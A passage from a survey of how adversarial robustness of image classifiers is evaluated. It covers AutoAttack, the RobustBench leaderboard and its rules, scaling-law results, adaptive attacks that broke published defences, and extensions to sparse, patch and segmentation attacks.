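A greedy procedure much like AutoAE's picks the attacks for a chosen budget, counted in forward and backward passes. On 13 defences not used to build it, the l2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under l-infinity, the setting that most papers report, the ensemble did so on at most 10 of the 13. Scionis and colleagues measure how close an ensemble comes to the best result of their pool. An ensemble will score well on this measure if every attack in the pool fails on a defence, but the score will then be uninformative.

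### AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

None of these has replaced AutoAttack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) attributes its popularity to its reliability. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it the "community-standard ensemble attack" and use it for all the robustness figures in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*.

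*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relies mainly on gradient attacks simpler than AutoAttack and cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These objections concern the threat model more than the search. Robust accuracy counts any misclassified image within the limit as a failure, whether or not a separate detector would have noticed the change.

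In practice, "AutoAttack" in a paper may not mean the full procedure. Some researchers run the official code, as in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Others lack the compute to do so. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version without FAB, with 40 iterations instead of 100, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and acknowledges that this version misses some borderline images. Leaving out FAB makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but FAB was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's network. The smaller sample also adds a standard error of about one percentage point when accuracy is near 60%, which is larger than the improvement reported for many new defences.

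## The RobustBench leaderboard and model collection

The 2020 audit covered only the defences that existed at the time, and new ones kept appearing. Earlier contests at NeurIPS could rank only the models entered by a fixed deadline. RobustML, a website that collects claims about defences, relied on outsiders to test the entries, and they did so too rarely. Croce and colleagues therefore built RobustBench, a permanent ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack under the same limits.

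The rankings cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The l-infinity limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR limit. The maintainers test on a fixed random sample of 5,000 ImageNet images because attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long.

### Three admission rules

AutoAttack is only reliable on models that its attacks can work with, so a submitted model has to meet three conditions.

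A model on the leaderboard must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. If a network first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient attacks make no progress. An attacker can switch to a black-box attack, which is usually weaker, or replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation. The right approximation depends on the defence, so a standard test can't include it. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients.

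The model must also always produce the same output for the same image. Averaging gradients over many random draws helps when attacking randomised defences but isn't always enough, and robust accuracy means something different when the output can change between runs. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove guarantees.

Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Some defences do, for instance by searching for the image closest to the input that a generator can produce and classifying that one instead. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of the search, which takes a lot of computation or doesn't work at all. Attacking such defences usually requires losses designed by hand.

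These rules may keep out defences that work, and Croce and colleagues concede that the rules could discourage research on the kinds of defence they exclude. They preferred that risk to publishing inflated figures, and say they will lift a restriction once there is a reliable standard test for the models it excludes.

### From submission to ranking

To enter a model, a researcher first runs the RobustBench software on it. According to the project description by Croce and colleagues, the software measures clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack and writes both to a file. The researcher adds the architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy given in the paper, then opens a request on the project's GitHub page. For example, the file for a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack result of 53.42%.

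Every entry needs a public paper, which can be a preprint, and the maintainers also need the checkpoint, the file with the trained weights. Researchers who don't want to publish their weights can email them to the maintainers, who then list the model without distributing it. Without a checkpoint, an entry can appear temporarily based on the researchers' own AutoAttack run, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

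For all other entries, the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on a single graphics card to test one CIFAR-10 network this way. Across four runs with different random seeds, the result had a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. Less robust models take less time because AutoAttack skips images on which an earlier attack succeeded.

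Anyone can report a stronger attack on a listed model. The table therefore shows both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation. The second figure determines the rank. The two usually agree or differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point, although attacks adapted to specific models have lowered the accuracy of some entries by several points.

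The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points further than the white-box attacks did. This automates the check for one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of masked gradients. The idea came from Xiao and colleagues' defence, whose accuracy fell further, to 7.40%, when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

In the April 2026 CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity attacks, two of the 99 entries carry the warning. Another 32 are marked "unknown", probably because the maintainers tested those models before the warning existed. Some overestimates do not trigger the warning. For example, an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, but its entry had not triggered the warning.

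### The model zoo

Many researchers publish the weights of their networks, but using them can take a lot of work, because networks differ in small details of architecture and in how they rescale the input. RobustBench's model zoo puts the networks into a common PyTorch format. A user can download and load one with a single line of code that gives the model's name, the dataset and the threat model. In 2021 the zoo had more than 80 models, which took up 24 gigabytes on a Google Drive plan that cost two dollars a month.

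The model zoo also helps people who design attacks. Previously, they mostly tested new attacks on two networks, Mądry and colleagues' and the one trained with TRADES. After years of this, the best attack on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best, a difference of three images. An attack could come out ahead in such a comparison because it suited that network. With dozens of models available, its designers can check whether it also does better on others.

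Attacks from other libraries also run on these models. In the project's tutorial, PGD from Foolbox leaves one model with 58% accuracy, while two versions of Auto-PGD leave it with 52%. The tutorial uses only 50 images, so the difference is three images.

RobustBench updates its tables with results from newer attacks. On CIFAR-100, it credits MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, with lowering the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and a smaller model's from 38.83% to 38.77%. Out of 10,000 images, MALT therefore found only one additional failure for the first model and six for the second that AutoAttack had missed.

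### The rankings in spring 2026

On 2 April 2026, the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity attacks had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, listed under 2018, ranked 79th with 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy. An ordinary network came last, with 0% robust accuracy and 94.78% clean accuracy.

The other rankings have changed at different rates. The 2021 figures are from the RobustBench paper, and the 2026 figures are from the model zoo's May listing.

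| Ranking | Limit | Best robust accuracy, 2021 | Best robust accuracy, 2026 | Clean accuracy of the 2026 leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 66.56% | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 82.32% | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 36.88% | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The gain was largest on ImageNet, but its 2021 table had only five robust models, all residual networks. The leading models in 2026 use newer architectures, such as the Swin transformer.

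New entries seem to have stopped. The newest models in the April 2026 tables date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported the same in July. Repository statistics last updated around August 2025 show that the software by Croce and colleagues last changed in about March of that year. It isn't clear whether researchers stopped submitting models or the maintainers stopped adding them. Either way, the tables can't show whether a defence from 2025 or 2026 is better than the 2024 leader.

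### Synthetic images and larger networks

Nearly all the top CIFAR-10 models still use adversarial training. They use more training images and larger networks than Mądry and colleagues' model, and some pairs of models in the table show how much each change contributes. Most of these networks are WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers followed by a width factor.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 57.14% robust accuracy without additional images and 65.87% with them. A year later they replaced the additional images with 100 million generated ones, and the same architecture reached 66.10%. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, presumably because the generators are trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

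Network size mattered nearly as much. With the same 100 million images, a small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%.

The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 20 million images from a better generator and got 67.31% robust accuracy, almost four points more than Gowal and colleagues got with 100 million. The two groups also trained their networks somewhat differently, so the generator may not explain the whole gain.

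### What the scaling laws predict

The current leader came out of an attempt to measure these effects systematically. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. Their main formula for the loss on test images is equivalent to

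$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. Only better images reduce the third term, which would still be $E$ with a perfect generator. The formula also predicted the losses well for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

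According to the fit, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. The 2023 record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They then reached the 73.71% by training a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one.

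The outlook for further scaling is poor. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024. Training the leading model took a little over $10^{21}$. Because the prediction extends the curve almost a billionfold beyond the data, both the 90% and the computation estimate are very rough. The prediction also assumes the same kind of network and training, and Bartoldson and colleagues think that better algorithms and architectures would reduce the computation needed.

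To find out why accuracy might level off, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would get all the other test images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four people named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

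So changes within the 8/255 limit can alter an image's true label, contrary to the benchmark's assumption, at least when the attacked network is robust. The number of such images is uncertain because the only human participants were three of the researchers, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people also misjudge some of the originals. Average accuracy on the clean versions of the same 2,629 images was about 25 points higher, but still well short of perfect.

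### Confidence and other properties of robust models

With so many models in one format, Croce and colleagues could also check in 2021 what else changes when a network becomes robust. The clearest result concerned calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure calibration error, they sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of images. A model that is right on 85% of images but always has a confidence of 64% would have a calibration error of 21%.

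That was the average error for the l-infinity robust models on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had 4%, and the worst robust model had 70%. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, but almost all the robust ones were underconfident, plausibly because they learn from attacked images, which they get wrong far more often than clean ones.

Much of the error comes from the scale of the logits. For most robust models, the best temperature was below one, so dividing the logits by it raises confidence. This correction removed most, but not all, of the difference between the robust models and the ordinary network.

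Low confidence on familiar images might be acceptable if a model were even less confident on unfamiliar ones. Croce and colleagues tested this using CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures as outliers and confidence as the detection score. Most l-infinity robust models separated outliers from CIFAR-10 images less well than the ordinary network did. Additional training data helped ordinary networks do this, but not robust ones. The l2 robust models were about as good as the ordinary network, except for one by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, which was better because its training also lowered the worst-case confidence on outliers. Robustness to small changes therefore doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence far from the training data.

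Robust accuracy differed greatly between classes and was especially low for deer under l-infinity attacks, though the differences shrank as overall robustness improved. Earlier work had suggested that robust training makes it easier to tell whether an image was in the training set. Croce and colleagues found that this depended mainly on how much better a model did on training images than on test images, and that training images were harder to identify for some robust models than for the ordinary one.

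Adversarial training also helps on average against common image corruptions, but not against every kind. In the project's tutorial, an ordinary network classifies 74.4% of images with the heaviest fog correctly, while three networks that are robust to attacks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but most of its tables include only one undefended model for comparison, and the rest include none. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in four of the rankings with published results for undefended classifiers. One comparison used the most accurate undefended classifier on each dataset, and another used an undefended network with the same architecture as the robust model. The figures are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

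| Ranking | Robust models | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best classifier overstates the effect of robust training, because that classifier usually has a different and stronger architecture. Comparisons within the same architecture are more informative, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the models. Most of the others are compared with a related network. For example, the WideResNet-70-16 is compared with a WideResNet-40-8, which may be less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would be.

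The averages also include many old models. The largest loss on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, is for a small network trained for provable robustness. Its robust accuracy is certain to be between 32.24% and 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The ten most robust models in the same ranking average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

For the current CIFAR-10 leader, the estimated loss of accuracy depends almost entirely on which ordinary classifier it is compared with. Its accuracy of 93.68% is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 1.1 points below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists. That network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. Measuring the loss properly would require training the leader's own architecture on the same 500 million samples without attacks. Bunzel lists ordinary versions of such large networks as future work.

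## Where a standard attack is not enough

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a defence can hamper all four of its attacks, usually unintentionally, and still fail against a different attack. In the RobustBench table for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, only four entries have AutoAttack results more than two points above their best known robust accuracy, and all four add an unusual component to the network.

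### How four entries misled AutoAttack

Two of the four come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They start from a network that adversarial training has already made robust and leave its weights unchanged. In front of every activation function they insert an operator that treats each channel (the output of one filter) separately. One pass over the training set gives the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The operator then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

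$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, while an attacker can still exploit small changes in them. Suppose the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Their operator then changes every value between 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.2. Raising a value from 0.25 to 0.29 has no effect, but at 0.31 the output jumps. The derivative is zero within this range, so an attacker cannot tell from the gradient that the edge is near. Amini and colleagues knew about the zero derivative, and because it would also have hindered training, they add the operator only afterwards.

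Athalye and colleagues had published a remedy in 2018, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the prediction with the real operator, but replaces it with a smooth function of similar output when computing the gradient. The identity is the obvious substitute here, because the operator never changes a value by more than $\alpha\sigma$. With BPDA, Auto-PGD lowered the robust accuracy of the better MeanSparse model from 75.28% to 73.10%.

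The neural-ODE defence by Kang and colleagues fails for another reason. It uses the features that a robust classifier computes before its last layer as the starting point of a differential equation. A numerical solver follows the equation for a fixed time, and a final layer classifies the result. The equation has stable equilibria, so slightly different starting points should converge and the effect of a small perturbation should fade.

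Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the whole model and on the underlying classifier, then transferred the images from the classifier to the whole model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that the AutoAttack software returns the original image whenever its attacks fail. Because the underlying classifier was robust, most of the transferred images were unmodified. Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD on the classifier and kept the image with the highest loss, whether or not it fooled the classifier. The images that did not fool it probably lie close to the decision boundary, where a small shift of the boundary is enough to turn some of them into errors.

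On 1,000 images, a classifier trained with TRADES had 53.9% robust accuracy by itself. With the added layer, it had 60.9% under the transferred AutoAttack images but 52.2% under the transferred Auto-PGD images. For the larger model on the leaderboard, the transferred images lowered robust accuracy from 71.28% to 65.02%, and also counting AutoAttack's successes lowered it to 64.20%.

The k-winners-take-all defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations, so the output jumps whenever a different set of activations is largest. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the margin between the logits along a random direction. They found flat plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes below 0.1% of the pixel range, so a gradient describes only the plateau on which the attacker computed it.

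A single run of Square Attack misses many adversarial examples on such a network. Thirty restarts, together with one run of Auto-PGD, reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope of the loss over a wide neighbourhood, because averaging smooths out the jumps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%; Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0%.

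| Defence | Under AutoAttack | Best known | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

Against known attacks, the network in each of the first three rows was more robust without the defence. AutoAttack had shown an improvement each time, and Amini and colleagues had announced the 72.08% as a record.

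### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr, Brendel and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all along with twelve other defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each built on a different idea. By then nearly every paper on a defence included an adaptive attack, compared with a third of papers in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences substantially, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. Before publishing, they offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of every defence, and all but one team, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

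They needed no new techniques. For each defence they read the paper and the source code, wrote down guesses about why the original attack might have failed, and tested them. They then built a loss function, optimised it with a method as close to plain gradient descent as possible, and revised it after each failure. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, many of which had reused an adaptive attack that broke a different defence without fitting it to the new one.

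The loss function often needed the most thought. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Several evaluations had used inconsistent losses, so their attacks could fail even with a perfect optimiser. One example involves a detector by Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images.

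This detector flags an image if its predicted class changes often under noise, or if the classifier's confidence without noise is unusually high. It catches PGD images by their high confidence, because PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily pushes its images back across, and the detector catches them by that change of class.

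Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ with the same logits, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The attack gives an image ordinary logits, and therefore ordinary confidence. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% Roth and colleagues reported in their own evaluation. When the attackers also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none. Averaging alone had not been enough in the original paper, because the loss used there still rewarded excessive confidence.

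Adding adversarial training to weak defences did not fix them either, and several of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples for the modified network, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The newer automatic ensembles don't contradict this. The one Scionis and colleagues proposed in 2026, for example, selects from existing attacks, so it would not have produced the logit-matching loss. But the 2020 conclusion predates AI agents that can read a defence's code and program an attack, so it is weak evidence about what they can do.

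### Planting an adversarial example

Breaking a defence takes expertise and time. It is easier to show that an evaluation was too weak to support its claim, and Roland Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini designed a test for this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw random images well inside the allowed set around the test image, and others exactly at the limit.
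2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner images and one for those at the limit. It must separate them perfectly, otherwise skip this test image.
4. Scale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on the resulting network.

Every image sampled at the limit is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the allowed set and gets a different class from the test image. An attack that finds none has failed at a task with a known solution. Most of the network is unchanged, so whatever hampers the attack is probably present both before and after the change. Scaling the logits also matters, because logits that are too large can prevent an attack from finding adversarial examples.

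Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed at least 95% of the time to pass. The original attacks on eleven defences fell short, and other researchers had already broken nine of those defences. The remaining two were more informative because nobody yet knew whether they worked.

One defence was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The code had not frozen the network's batch normalisation, so the network changed while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

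The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector. An attack must both fool the classifier and escape detection, so the test has two versions. In the regular version, the planted examples don't trigger the detector. In the inverted version, the attack must find examples that do, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

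Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, a sound attack was given the class the model predicted instead of the true class, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the model's mistake. The test can't reveal this error because in its two-class problem the predicted class is always the true class. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images.

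That case shows why the test has to include a random attack with about as many queries as the real one. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner images or easier by adding images at the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse. They don't say how large the difference has to be, so the evaluator has some discretion.

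A failed test also doesn't show that a defence has no robustness, or that the attack is useless. Against a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, Auto-PGD failed the test although it had reduced robust accuracy to 8.16%. FAB passed and reduced robust accuracy to 0.71%.

### Defences that adapt at test time

RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. Croce and colleagues, a team from Tübingen, DeepMind and the company Everyday Robots, examined nine defences of this kind. Most adjust the image before classifying it, and the others adjust the network's activations or let a solver compute them. This table gives eight of the nine, at the usual limit on perturbation size for CIFAR-10. The time is relative to that of the underlying classifier, and the last three columns are robust accuracies in per cent.

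| Designers | What the defence does at test time | Time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Underlying classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
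| Hwang and colleagues | Makes the image look unattacked to a second network | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | Restores structure shared by altered copies of the image | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Qian and colleagues | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
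| Yoon and colleagues | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Where the underlying classifier was already robust, as in the first five rows, the defence added nothing and usually did harm. The clearest gain is in the last row, from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better at a tiny fraction of the running time. (The ninth defence, which the team tested at the smaller limit of 2/255, fell from 34.5% to 5.6%.)

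The defence by Alfarra and colleagues could not have worked, because it never changes the classifier's prediction. It alters the image to raise confidence in the class already predicted, so the adversarial examples stay the same. Its only effect is to make confidence high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and hinders attacks that use gradients or scores. Under RayS, which uses only the predicted class, robust accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence. Transferred Auto-PGD images lowered both figures to 63.7%.

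No single attack was best against all nine defences. Against the defence by Shi and colleagues, the team averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes the whole adjustment towards a wrong answer. BPDA with the identity would have used only the gradient at the final, adjusted image. For the defence by Yoon and colleagues, the original evaluation had replaced the noise removal with the identity. This was unnecessary because every step has a derivative. Averaging the true gradient over 200 random draws worked much better.

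Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, and in this paper they and their co-authors write that it is not designed for defences that adapt at test time, and that attacks built for static models may fail against such defences. They advise evaluators to transfer failed attempts as well as successful ones, to try black-box attacks, and always to write an attack for the specific defence. Their results don't rule out adaptation at test time, and they suggest it could be worthwhile if it increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's.

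### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object that the benchmark's changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector would catch them. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to split an image into patterns of different fineness, then passes the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier. One version uses the image itself and another uses the network's internal activations.

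On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image. The image-based version of the detector, using a random forest, caught all of AutoAttack's images but missed 53% of DeepFool's and 43% of Carlini-Wagner's. On ImageNet pictures, the detector's miss rate for AutoAttack fell from 11% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to practical applications, and worry that such a harsh benchmark discourages methods that would be useful in practice.

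The comparison shows less than it seems to, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network, whereas most of AutoAttack's attacks don't minimize the change and can use the full limit. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller limits and still found AutoAttack easier to detect. But all their networks were trained without adversarial examples, while the benchmark is meant to rank robust networks, which any attack needs larger changes to fool.

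None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector either. The logit-matching attack on Roth and colleagues' detector shows how much that can matter. Adding a detector to a classifier creates a different defence, whose robustness is unknown until someone attacks both together. The doubt about resolution is harder to dismiss, since most published robustness figures are for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

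### Small total changes: the l1 norm

Robustness in one norm is a poor predictor of robustness in another. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 audit keeps 59.53% accuracy under l-infinity attacks but 8.3% under l1 attacks with a limit of 12. Within an l1 limit, an attacker can change a few values drastically and leave the rest of the image alone.

Existing versions of PGD were weak in this setting, and Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, traced part of the problem to how they handled the pixel range. The changes must sum to at most 12, and every value must stay between 0 and 1. Earlier attacks enforced these two constraints one after the other. For example, if an image has two values, both 0.5, and the limit is 1, a gradient step might move them to 2.5 and 1.0. The nearest point within the limit is (1.5, 0.5), and clipping it to the pixel range gives (1.0, 0.5), which uses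 only half the permitted change. The nearest point that meets both constraints is (1.0, 1.0), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein showed how to compute this point with essentially the same effort.

The pixel range also changes the best direction for a step. Because each value must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't use the whole budget of 12 on the value with the largest gradient. The best step pushes that value to 0 or 1, then the value with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out. For random images this takes more than 24 values on average. The l1 version of Auto-PGD therefore adapts how many values it changes per step. It starts with a fifth of them and changes fewer as the best image found so far differs from the original in fewer values. It also runs the first 60% of its iterations under limits of 36 and then 24, because good points are easier to find in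 a larger set.

This attack, FAB and an adapted Square Attack together form an l1 version of AutoAttack. On eight of the 12 models tested, l1-AutoAttack did at least as well as five rival attacks combined. It also showed that some reported robust accuracies were inflated, with one falling from 59.63% to 7.6%. Croce and Hein then used their attack for adversarial training, which had failed with earlier l1 attacks. Their model reached 60.3% robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next best model. The rival attacks lowered the new model's accuracy slightly further, to 59.7%, perhaps because it had adapted a little to the attack used in its training.

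### A few pixels or a patch

Gradients help less when the attack is limited in how many pixels it can alter, because choosing which pixels to alter is a discrete problem. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search instead. The attack starts with randomly chosen pixels and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. Each iteration swaps some of these pixels for new ones, with each channel randomly set to 0 or 1, and keeps the swap if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The number of pixels swapped per iteration falls over time.

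A black-box attack that changed 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, made a standard ResNet-50 misclassify 95.8% of the attacked images. The best white-box attack reached only 81.2%, so the black-box attack measured robustness more accurately, which hardly ever happens under l-infinity limits.

Croce and colleagues also tested a Bethge lab model that classifies handwritten digits by searching for the best reconstruction under each class. Its designers had measured an error of 31% when altering up to 12 pixels. An attack using random search raised this to 55%. Computing gradients through the model's own search was too computationally demanding, so a strong black-box attack was the practical way to test it.

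To make an adversarial patch, the attack searches for both the content and the position of a small square. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the image, fooled the ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images within 10,000 queries. The attack can also produce a single patch of 50 by 50 pixels that makes a network assign many different images to a chosen class, wherever the patch appears in the image. This worked on about 70% of images for VGG, another standard network, compared with 46% for the best earlier method that doesn't need a substitute model.

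### Segmentation and vision-language models

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker has to change 100,000 or more predictions with one perturbation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why the cross-entropy loss works poorly for this. The attack follows the sum of the gradients from all pixels, and the gradient with respect to a pixel's logits grows as the correct class becomes less likely. A misclassified pixel with a 1% probability for the correct class has a gradient at least seven times as large as a correctly classified pixel with a 90% probability. Most of the gradient that the attack follows therefore comes from pixels that are already misclassified.

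They use three other losses. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Its gradient vanishes as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, which would be a defect in image classification but here shifts the effort to pixels that are still classified correctly. The second is the cross-entropy restricted to those pixels. The third adds larger weights for pixels of rare classes, because the usual quality measure for segmentation averages over classes.

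The ensemble runs Auto-PGD for 300 iterations on each loss, starting at twice the perturbation limit and reducing it in two steps. It keeps the worst result for each image. On a robust model for PASCAL VOC, it left 28.1% of pixels correct at a limit of 12/255, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier attack. At 4/255, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. An earlier defence, DDC-AT, kept 0.2% of pixels correct at 2/255, so its adversarial training gave almost no protection.

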